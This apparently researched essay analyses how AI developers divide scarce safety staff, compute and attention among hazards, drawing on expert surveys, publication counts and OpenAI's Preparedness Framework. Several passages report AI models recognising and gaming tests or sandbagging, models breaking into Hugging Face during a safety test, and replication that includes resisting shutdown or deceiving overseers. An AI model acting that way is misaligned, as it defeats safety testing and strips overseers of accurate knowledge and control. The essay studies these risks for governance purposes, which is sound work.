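# Allocating limited safety effort between central and peripheral AI hazards

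## What central and peripheral hazards are, and why organisations must choose

Organisations that build AI systems do not have enough safety staff to address every hazard, so they have to rank the hazards and divide their safety effort, which is the staff time, computing power and management attention that go into reducing harm from their systems. A central hazard is one that an organisation treats as dominating the harm its systems could do, because the harm would be very severe, could not be reversed, or would make other hazards worse. A peripheral hazard is one that the organisation ranks as secondary for its safety staff. This ranking only sets priorities and does not mean that peripheral hazards hurt the people they affect any less.

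A developer with a safety team of ten might plan to release a new model in three months. The model may give useful help to someone making a biological weapon, and it may act against its instructions when it works on its own. Some users will grow emotionally dependent on it. It also gives biased answers to some questions and invents facts. An even split would put two people on each problem, which is probably too few to run a credible biological-weapons test, since that takes biologists to write the tasks and engineers to run them. Putting seven people on weapons would leave three for the other four problems, most of which users already meet every day.

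The hazards at both ends of that list are real. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report also says that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps and that a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness.

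### Hazard, harm, risk and expected harm

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe enough, applies that definition to AI. Harm is the injury or damage itself. Safety engineers have traditionally counted physical and environmental harm, and they increasingly count some psychological harm too. This change matters for the team of ten because emotional dependence would hardly count as a hazard under the older usage.

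A hazard differs from a risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the hazard of a language model producing text whose bias disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. The risk depends on what harm that text leads to and how often. The paper rates the severity as "critical" where the text could lead to physical or mental injuries to several people. A biased limerick would presumably rate lower.

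*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards' definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The product-safety definition is the right one for dividing safety effort, because under the general one a missed launch date is a risk and could rank above biased answers.

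Expected harm turns risk into a single quantity: the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A hazard usually has several ways of going wrong, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the standard way to handle this, which is to write down each scenario with its likelihood and its consequence. The expected harm of the hazard is then the sum over separate scenarios:

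expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

where p is the probability of a scenario over some period and h is the harm if it happens.

Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and another kills 100 people almost every year. Both have an expected harm of about 100 deaths a year. Many people would still give priority to the first because a society can't learn from a million deaths and try again. Others would give priority to the second because a team can see whether its work is helping. The comparison also depends on the 1 in 10,000 estimate, which can't be checked because there have been too few catastrophes. If the true chance is ten times higher, the first hazard has ten times the expected harm of the second, and if it is ten times lower, it has a tenth.

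### Three meanings of "central"

Two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about which hazards are central if they define "central" differently.

Often they mean severity: the central hazards are the ones that could do the most damage. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put this question to 272 experts in a Delphi study, a survey in rounds where people give ratings, read each other's anonymous reasons and revise. The experts rated 24 risks over five years. Assuming no new AI-specific precautions, they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophic harm, which could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. So far this is what one would expect. But false information, the category closest to the team's "invented facts", came fifth of the 24, with an average severity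 of 3.44 on a five-point scale against 3.49 for weapons. The gap opens up only in the catastrophic tail, where false information gets 12.8%. Whether invented facts belong with weapons therefore depends on whether one ranks by the average outcome or by the worst one. (These are averages of what experts believe, and no one has calibrated them against events.)

Even experts' top concerns don't always match their severity rankings. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone on the panel to pick their top three concerns, "overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

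Other people call a hazard central when it arises from the system's own behaviour and doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. The worry is usually called misalignment, a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend or value. By this definition, help with biological weapons is peripheral, however many people it could kill, because somebody has to want the weapon. One reasonable argument for sorting hazards this way is that police and health agencies can act against a person with a plan, whereas changing how the model behaves is mostly up to its developer. But sorting by origin groups minor hazards with severe ones. The *International AI Safety Report* lists both invented facts and loss of control (systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way back) as malfunctions.

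A hazard can also be central because it is decisive, meaning that solving it or failing to solve it largely settles whether the other safety work matters. The clearest current example is a model that can tell a test from real use, or that finds loopholes in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both have become more common, and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release as a result. Suppose the team's biologists spend two months measuring how much the model helps with weapons, and the model recognises the test and does badly. Their work is then wasted, because the team records a misleadingly low score and leaves the strong safeguards off.

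Outside testers have already had a similar problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's behaviour on the tests.

Whether gaming a test is a central or peripheral hazard thus depends on how hazards are ranked. It ranks near the bottom by direct damage, because a model that cheats on a test in a sealed environment has injured nobody. But it ranks at the top if the criterion is how much a failure would undermine the rest of the safety work.

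The team of ten might sort its problems as follows, with test-gaming split off into a sixth row. Other teams would dispute some of the entries.

| Hazard | Could the worst case be catastrophic? | Does it arise from the system's own behaviour? | Is it decisive for other safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | No, a person must misuse the model | No |
| Acting against instructions | Yes, in more capable systems | Yes | Often |
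| Recognising and gaming tests | Not directly | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional dependence | Unlikely for one user, but there are many users | Partly | No |
| Biased answers | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Invented facts | Disputed | Yes | Rarely |

No single column gives the right order. An organisation does have to know which column it is reading from when it calls something central.

### Why money does not quickly remove the shortage

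The shortage persists even at the biggest developers, which have the money to hire more people.

One reason is the shortage of people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Only a fraction of them have the right experience. METR employs 35 people and has offered salaries of up to $503,000 a year. In a Business Insider interview relayed by 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says that it can raise the funds it needs but is held back by the supply of people. Barnes is recruiting, so she has an interest in saying this, but an unfilled post at half a million dollars a year is fairly good evidence of a shortage.

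Training newcomers helps less than one might expect from how many there are. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring needs from spring 2026, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field this year. Most are junior and need supervision from senior researchers, who are scarce, so employers wait for people who can work alone from the start. If a company doubles its safety staff in a year, its few experienced people may have time for little except supervision. Information security skills are also scarce. Nearly half of the AI-lab posts on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, asked for them, and few programmes teach them to people heading into AI safety. The review acknowledges that much of its evidence is old or anecdotal, but Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports a similar shortage. There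 are too few qualified people to staff the outside auditors that some lawmakers want, and training them may take longer than many realise.

The work also has a deadline. A test that finishes a month after release can't inform the release, and a specialist who accepts an offer today may not start for months. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside testers who now get days with a model instead of weeks. In-house teams have better access but work to the same launch date. The real deadline may come before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded from this that a capable misaligned model will do its harm during training or internal testing.

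Computing power is also limited, and chips running safety tests can't be used at the same time to train the next model or serve customers. Tests have become longer and more expensive as models have improved, and filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs use computing power for as long as the product runs. The materials needed for a test can also be hard to get. One testing firm told Axios that a properly hard cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that it would be bidding against governments for them.

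Hiring expands management attention less than it expands the other parts of safety effort. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat model (the account of how harm would come about) for every Tracked Category, a capability that the company measures at each covered release and prepares safeguards for. Each new category gives that group more to review. At most companies, the same executives settle disputes about safety and about launches, and they face commercial pressure because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

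### Who makes the choice, and in what order

Safety leads make most of the day-to-day decisions, such as who works on which test and which warning signs to investigate further. Executives decide larger matters, such as headcount, computing budgets and release dates. Some decisions need higher approval. Under NVIDIA's framework, a business-unit leader must approve the detailed assessment of a model in the second-highest risk class, and an independent committee must approve one in the highest. Boards can oversee whether the company follows its own policy. Regulators make some work compulsory, which largely determines how staff are assigned when they are scarce. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

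The people most exposed to a bad division of safety effort mostly don't decide how it is divided. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable to AI risks and gave the main responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest public record of which hazards developers treat as central. In these documents, a company lists the severe risks it tests for and the safeguards that each level of risk requires. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By METR's list of what each framework covers, eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, three explicitly cover misalignment or loss of control, and two cover discrimination.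 None covers emotional dependence or invented facts, though the companies may still work on these hazards elsewhere. Microsoft's framework, for example, sends models in its lower risk classes to a separate Responsible AI programme.

Standard risk management has its own sequence, which Ziosi and colleagues give as planning, identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them and reducing them until they are acceptable. A team that could do all of that for every hazard would have no allocation problem. One that can't has to make a further set of decisions, and the order matters because each relies on the one before:

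1. **Count present effort.** The organisation finds out how many hours, how much computing power and how much senior time each hazard gets now, including work that product or legal teams do under another name.
2. **Classify the hazards.** It decides which are central and writes down in which sense. OpenAI has five published criteria for its own version of this step.
3. **Divide the staff.** ISO 31000 advises effort in proportion to expected harm, but the team also has to ask how much harm one more person would prevent. It may set a staffing floor, a minimum that a hazard keeps whatever its rank.
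4. **Organise the teams.** Someone has to own each hazard, and someone has to have the authority to move people when a test result or an incident changes the picture.
5. **Check for error.** The organisation looks for signs that it divided its effort wrongly, such as a complaint that nobody had time to read or a test that a model passed by cheating, and goes back to the count.

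## Finding out where safety effort goes now

An organisation needs to know how it divides its safety effort now before it can divide it better. The staffing plan is a poor guide because urgent work pulls people off their assigned hazards and plans go out of date. An auditor can instead use the records of one recent period, such as the run-up to the last release, to fill in a grid with a row for each hazard and a column for each resource.

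### Counting effort from the inside

Staff time is the most useful column and the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the team of ten planned to put seven people on biological weapons and three on everything else. Over a 12-week release cycle, that is 84 person-weeks for weapons and 36 for the other four problems, or nine each. The safety lead then asks everyone what they did. The weapons group lost 30 person-weeks to hiring interviews and a security scare, which leaves 54. Four people in customer support spent the whole period answering distressed users, which adds 48 person-weeks to the nine planned for emotional dependence and brings its total to 57, more than weapons got.

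That total is misleading too, because the support staff can't change the model and can only help people after the harm has started. It helps to record beside each entry whether the person could change the model, could test it, or could only respond to complaints. Work that addresses several hazards needs its own row. For example, if an engineer finds a way to detect when a model has recognised that it is being tested, the results on both weapons and acting against instructions become more trustworthy. Any split of her hours between those two rows would be arbitrary.

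Outsiders can't ask the staff, so they sometimes count job advertisements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that has studied AI companies' careers pages, warns that advertisements describe the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. A team with 20 open posts could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. A single listing can also lead to ten hires or to none.

Companies keep better records of computing use than of staff time, because computing clusters normally log which job used which chips. The logs only help if teams label their jobs by hazard, and even then the totals give more weight to hazards whose work needs a lot of computing. An automated test of whether a model follows instructions over a long task may occupy many chips for days, while interviews with lonely users need almost none. Some training makes a model both safer and easier to sell. The auditor has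 to decide in advance how much of this training to count as safety work, since a company that counts all of it could claim that a large part of its computing goes to safety.

Another column is the number of evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) that the company runs on each hazard before a release. Outside graders already give credit for something like this. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with external testers. The count is a useful measure of breadth, but 20 ready-made question sets can take less work than one good weapons test, and the count includes tests that the model recognised and gamed. Recording how long staff spent on each test and whether a bad result could have delayed the release is more informative.

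Executive time is probably the hardest to measure. Calendars and the minutes of launch meetings show which hazards reached the people who can delay a release. But a hazard may be missing from the minutes because it is under control or because nobody senior has heard of it, and the minutes don't show which. A list of the decisions that each hazard changed, such as a postponed launch or a dropped feature, is more informative to the auditor than a total of hours. No large developer appears to publish either.

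### What company documents and research papers mention

Outsiders mostly have to work from published text. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched company documents and research papers to see which hazards they cover. They argue that AI safety work overlooks addiction to AI systems and deskilling, in which people lose skills because they leave the work to AI.

For the company documents, they collected technical reports, system cards (a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards) and a few blog posts from 2022 to 2025. These covered seven model series: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. They searched for keywords on what they call 12 topics, though their list has 14, and then read the passages to discard words used in some other sense. They grouped the topics into five areas:

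- discrimination and hate speech
- harmful content, such as violent or sexual material
- malicious uses, including cyberattacks, weapons and child abuse material
- information hazards, which cover factual errors and misinformation
- threats to cognition and mental health, including deskilling and addiction

Discrimination and hate speech were main concerns in the documents throughout the period. Developers also covered harmful content and malicious uses from early on, and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years. They widely discussed factual errors, because the models are well known to make them. They wrote much less about cognition and mental health.

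The gap is even larger in research papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. Papers on generative AI grew from about 900 in 2022, or 15% of the total, to about 9,000 in 2025, or half. Safety papers grew from about 600 to more than 2,000, but their share rose only from 9% to 12% because the conferences also grew. Information hazards and discrimination were the largest safety areas, followed by malicious uses and then harmful content, both with far fewer papers. Of the roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, 10 were about cognition and mental health, at most half a percent of the safety papers. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes critical work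 on AI, papers on information hazards again outnumbered everything else.

This order is close to the reverse of the one in frontier safety frameworks, nearly all of which cover weapons while few cover discrimination. Reading only the frameworks would give the impression that the field works mainly on weapons, and reading only the conference papers would do the same for errors and bias. The documents differ because companies write frameworks about harms that might make them hold back a model, while researchers write papers about problems they can study and publish on.

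### Why a mention is not a measure of effort

Chalkidis and Søgaard count a threat as "considered" if a document discusses it, evaluates it or states an intention to reduce it, even if no one acts on that intention. A sentence about cyberattacks therefore counts the same as months of testing. The documents also differ in length. xAI's entries before Grok 4 are all blog posts, so a topic may be missing only because the post was short. And if a team worked on emotional dependence for a year but published nothing, the count would be zero.

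The keyword search probably also missed some relevant papers, because the authors couldn't check thousands of conference papers by hand and used narrower terms to avoid false hits. Their published keywords for mental health and addiction include "emotional" and "dependence" but not "sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree with its user, even though they treat sycophancy as one of the things that make these systems addictive.

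The study's topics don't include loss of control, so it can't show whether deskilling gets less attention than misalignment. That is the comparison a safety lead would most like to have.

Still, better keywords are unlikely to turn 10 papers into 1,000. The paper's stated aim is to find general trends, not precise numbers, and the gap is wide enough for that.

### Five proposed causes

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five connected reasons for the pattern. One is that companies must obey the law, so they start with the hazards it covers, such as discrimination and illegal content. A second is that people pay for products they trust and feel comfortable with, which gives companies a commercial reason to reduce errors and offensive output, whereas persuading people to use a chatbot less would cost the company money.

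Harms also differ in how tangible they are. A violent image is easy to see, but dependence builds up across many conversations and is hard to spot early. A closely related cause is that some problems are easier to make progress on. Researchers already have labelled data for detecting offensive text, so a project on it will probably produce a result, which appeals to academics who need publications and companies that want to show improvement. The last cause is industry's influence on universities. Companies have money and computing power, and they hire away much of the talent, so academics end up studying whatever industry is working on.

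The authors say that this list is incomplete and rests heavily on their own perception, and they ask for research to test it. Their counts can't test it, because all five causes would produce roughly the same pattern. China may offer a test, because its internet regulator has announced interim measures for human-like AI services that include usage-time limits and reminders to users. If regulation drives attention, the documents for Qwen and DeepSeek should start to cover dependence before those for the American models do.

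A safety lead can use the five causes before anyone has tested them. When one row of the grid has far more hours than another, the lead can ask whether that is because the hazard is worse or because someone already had a dataset for it.

### Research before and after release

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined the balance between work done before a model's release and work on models already in use at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, filtered them by keyword, and used an OpenAI model to classify which were about safety or reliability. They then used the model to sort each of the remaining 1,178 papers, 383 with company authors and 795 with university authors, into one of eight categories.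 For most results, they divided credit for a paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

The study found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing, mostly for models before release. Universities do most of the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of a set of high-risk uses and behaviours, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. None covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

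The 4% is the high-risk papers' share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just those on safety (67 out of 1,527, after dividing the credit). On the same basis, the companies produced 255 safety papers, so they published about a quarter as many high-risk papers as safety papers, though the two groups overlap only partly. That is still not much, but it is well above 4%. The paper's appendix gives the companies' total as 1,272, which seems to leave out the safety papers, since it is exactly 255 lower.

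The labels also account for part of the tilt towards work before release. The authors define alignment as pre-deployment work and include in it making models helpful and functional, which many people would call product development. They also put several papers on sycophancy in that category, although users meet sycophancy every day in released products. For testing, they had two AI models go through the papers again. The models classified only about 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with models in use, and left many unclassified.

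The number of papers on a topic can be a poor measure of the effort going into it. Only four papers in the study's collection are about moderation and filtering, but companies run filters on live products all the time. An auditor who relied on papers would miss nearly all of that work.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of existential-risk thinking, which gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes. Chalkidis and Søgaard don't include the second among their five proposed causes, and counting papers can't establish it. Lack of data may also explain some of the gap. AI companies hold the records of how people use their systems, so university researchers who want to study chatbot dependence often can't get them.

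The two studies differ in method and, on some hazards, seem to contradict each other:

| | Chalkidis and Søgaard | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Documents for seven model series, and papers at leading conferences | Papers from five companies and six universities |
| Period | 2022 to 2025 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Sorting | Keywords, with a manual check of company documents only | Keywords plus an AI model for safety papers, keywords alone for high-risk areas |
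| Misalignment | Not counted | Counted under alignment |
| Bias | A leading area | Mostly university work |
| Factual errors and misinformation | A leading area | A gap |
| Addiction | Two papers | No papers |

The studies probably disagree about bias, again, because mentioning a hazard is different from putting effort into it. A developer can run a ready-made bias test, report the score in a system card and publish no research on bias. The studies disagree less about factual errors than they seem to. Accuracy was the companies' largest high-risk topic in the data of Strauss and colleagues, but its 24 papers were under 2% of everything the companies published on generative AI. Both studies find almost nothing on addiction. This is the most trustworthy result, at least as a finding about published research, though neither study shows what product teams do about addiction.

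### Headcount and spending at named developers

The most recent public headcount dates from March 2026. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, after the companies declined to supply figures. The full text, which Mint republished as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. Anthropic employs 119 of the 373, and the column gives no separate figures for the other three companies.

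Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. It counted work on aligning AI tools with human values, on security, and on keeping users from spiralling into psychosis. It also included some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. These choices raise the count, but it leaves out people who don't describe their work online and engineers who spend part of their week on safety.

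OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but again gave no figures. Anthropic said that its safety work runs through all its key teams, which may well be true, but any outsider would find that work hard to count. Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the share would be under 7%. The bigger limitation for allocation is that the estimate has no breakdown by hazard, so a weapons tester and someone working on users' mental health both count toward the same total of 373.

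Because better figures are lacking, people also compare companies by what they publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had an AI model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, with data up to 2025. The safety share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Finke doubts that this measures what he cares about, and readers gave further reasons for doubt. Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate website that the search missed. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of general science, which lowers its safety share. All three companies also keep most of their work on making models more capable unpublished, so the count misses most of the work that safety work should be compared with.

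Older counts are mainly of historical interest. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a Georgetown University estimate that safety made up 2% of AI research overall, and 5% of American papers from 2017 to 2021. Strauss and colleagues estimated that safety made up 16% of the companies' generative-AI papers and 12% of the universities'. These figures can't be used to identify a trend, because the Georgetown estimate is a share of all AI research, not just work on generative models.

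There seems to be no reliable public figure for what any of these developers spends on safety, in money or computing power. Their total spending is better known. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which drew on the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. That sum combines the cost of developing Claude with the cost of running it for customers, so we can't work out from it how much went to safety.

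The best-known figure for the share of resources going to safety is OpenAI's promise of 20%. According to Mint, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and said it would use 20% of its computing power on safety research, but it dissolved the team within a year. The 20% is what OpenAI intended to use, and finding out how much computing power the researchers got would require the company's own logs.

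## Deciding which hazards are central

Once a safety lead knows where effort goes now, they can decide which hazards should get more of it. An organisation can write a list of criteria and treat a hazard as central if it meets all of them. It can also ask experts to rate all the hazards on the same scale and work down from the top. OpenAI has published an unusually explicit set of criteria, and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is a recent expert ranking. Both methods put weapons and cyberattacks near the top. They differ over false information and manipulation, largely because they count different things as harm.

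### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), covers only risks of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it works on many smaller harms elsewhere, and that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

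A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
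- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

A risk has to pass all five tests to make the list. The net-new test probably excludes the most ordinary kinds of misuse. Criminals could already send convincing scam emails in 2021, so a model that writes another one adds nothing new. But a model that let one person run a fraud that used to take 500 people might pass, because the test also covers scale and cost.

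Because the baseline is also fixed, a hazard doesn't stop being net new when a rival releases a model that creates it. Under another part of the framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. A rival's release can therefore lead to weaker safeguards on a central hazard, but it doesn't make the hazard peripheral.

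Slow harms are less likely to pass the last test. Emotional dependence, for example, would probably fail it even if a very large number of users were affected, because it builds up over months and most people can presumably recover from it.

Hazards that pass the tests create a lot of work. For each Tracked Category, OpenAI maintains a threat model and sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and safeguards are then required during development as well. Staff run automated evaluations on every covered model and may add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

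OpenAI takes on lighter duties for a Research Category, which is a capability that could contribute to severe harm but doesn't pass all five tests. It commits to developing the threat model, improving the measurements and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. A team working on a Research Category may not have a deadline at every launch, as a team working on a Tracked Category does.

### Self-improvement, replication, nuclear weapons and persuasion

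Four of OpenAI's decisions show how the tests work, and each came with a stated reason.

OpenAI makes AI self-improvement, the ability of a system to speed up AI research and so improve itself, a Tracked Category because it presents a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk. In its view, AI capabilities could accelerate quickly in a way that is hard to track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI also says it can measure this capability separately from other kinds of autonomy. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One version of the Critical threshold is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

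Self-improvement fits the severity test poorly because faster research doesn't directly kill anyone. The harm comes later, if new capabilities arrive faster than the company can find and reduce their risks. So OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it is a decisive problem. The company still treats it as a future danger, and wrote in a September 2026 post that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

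OpenAI's framework classes autonomous replication and adaptation as a Research Category. The term means that a model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather the resources to keep going, and can cause severe harm through illegal activity along the way. The definition excludes any model that replicates by using a capability OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking. The first version of the framework grouped replication with self-improvement under "Model Autonomy". OpenAI separated them because the threat models for replication weren't mature enough for the scrutiny that a Tracked Category gets, but it said that replication could qualify later.

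OpenAI also makes nuclear and radiological capabilities a Research Category, although few hazards have a worse worst case. Its main reason is that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also notes that building a working nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that are hard to get. The hazard therefore falls short mainly on the measurable test, with some doubt about plausibility. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and checks how well the refusals work.

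Persuasion is in neither category. OpenAI tracked it in the first version but removed it in the second, saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now rely on its terms of service, which restrict use in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

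OpenAI doesn't say which of the five tests persuasion fails. It most likely fails severity, because the company mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence. That definition covers deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A stolen election might not directly involve any of these, however serious people thought it was. Persuasion might also fail the last test, since public opinion usually changes gradually and the change is sometimes reversible. It is harder to argue that persuasion isn't measurable, because OpenAI tracked it under the previous version.

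OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, describes Tracked Categories as established areas where the company has mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. To be tracked, a hazard must be both severe and well enough understood to test for at each release. The framework's two lists therefore do not rank hazards by danger. For example, cybersecurity is a Tracked Category and nuclear weapons are not, even though nuclear weapons could kill far more people than most cyberattacks.

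A capability can also become a Research Category because it could undermine the safeguards on everything else, even if it does no direct damage. Examples include "sandbagging", where a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use, and sabotaging or deceiving overseers. Both problems are decisive, but OpenAI puts them on the second list because its criteria cover the severe harm a capability could cause, not how many other safeguards it could undermine. OpenAI partly makes up for this with specific rules, such as requiring staff to find a way around sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

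### The rewrite announced in August 2026

These criteria may soon change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suits the systems the company builds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

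In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it apparently didn't. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached Critical under the existing framework. A new version doesn't seem to have appeared by mid-November. Posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include a revised set of rules for model behaviour but no new Preparedness Framework.

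OpenAI has since changed its practices. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires new monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, and that this monitoring checks every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) a model processes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. In the post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

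Most of this new effort goes into containing models and checking their behaviour before release. It addresses hazards closest to long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, both still Research Categories in the published framework. OpenAI has therefore moved effort towards these hazards without, so far, changing how it classifies them in public. As a result, readers can no longer correctly infer its priorities from the April 2025 lists alone.

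### One hazard on six lists

OpenAI has a different list in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are at least 20 times higher for deaths and at least 100 times higher for money. If a model helped someone carry out a cyberattack that caused $5 billion in losses, OpenAI would have to count it as a severe harm under the governance document, but the attack would fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

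The governance document has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI removed this risk from its own list in April 2025, but later included it in this document, which it wrote for regulators.

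OpenAI gives much less support for including manipulation on that list than for including the other three hazards. It sets out three capability tiers for each of the others, and says it estimates how likely and how severe their harms are, but it has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may deal with the problem better than evaluations before release. OpenAI also said when it published the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

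Other lists place manipulation differently. The EU Code, published in July 2025, names the same four risks, and companies that sign it must assess all of them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be a risk but made no commitments about them, because it thought nobody understood the capability well enough yet.

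| Document | Status of manipulation | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 1 (2023) | Tracked | Evaluate before release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Outside the framework | Usage rules, and monitoring after release |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | One of four systemic risks, without tiers | Monitoring after release, and more research |
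| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | One of four named risks | Assess the risk and decide whether it is acceptable |
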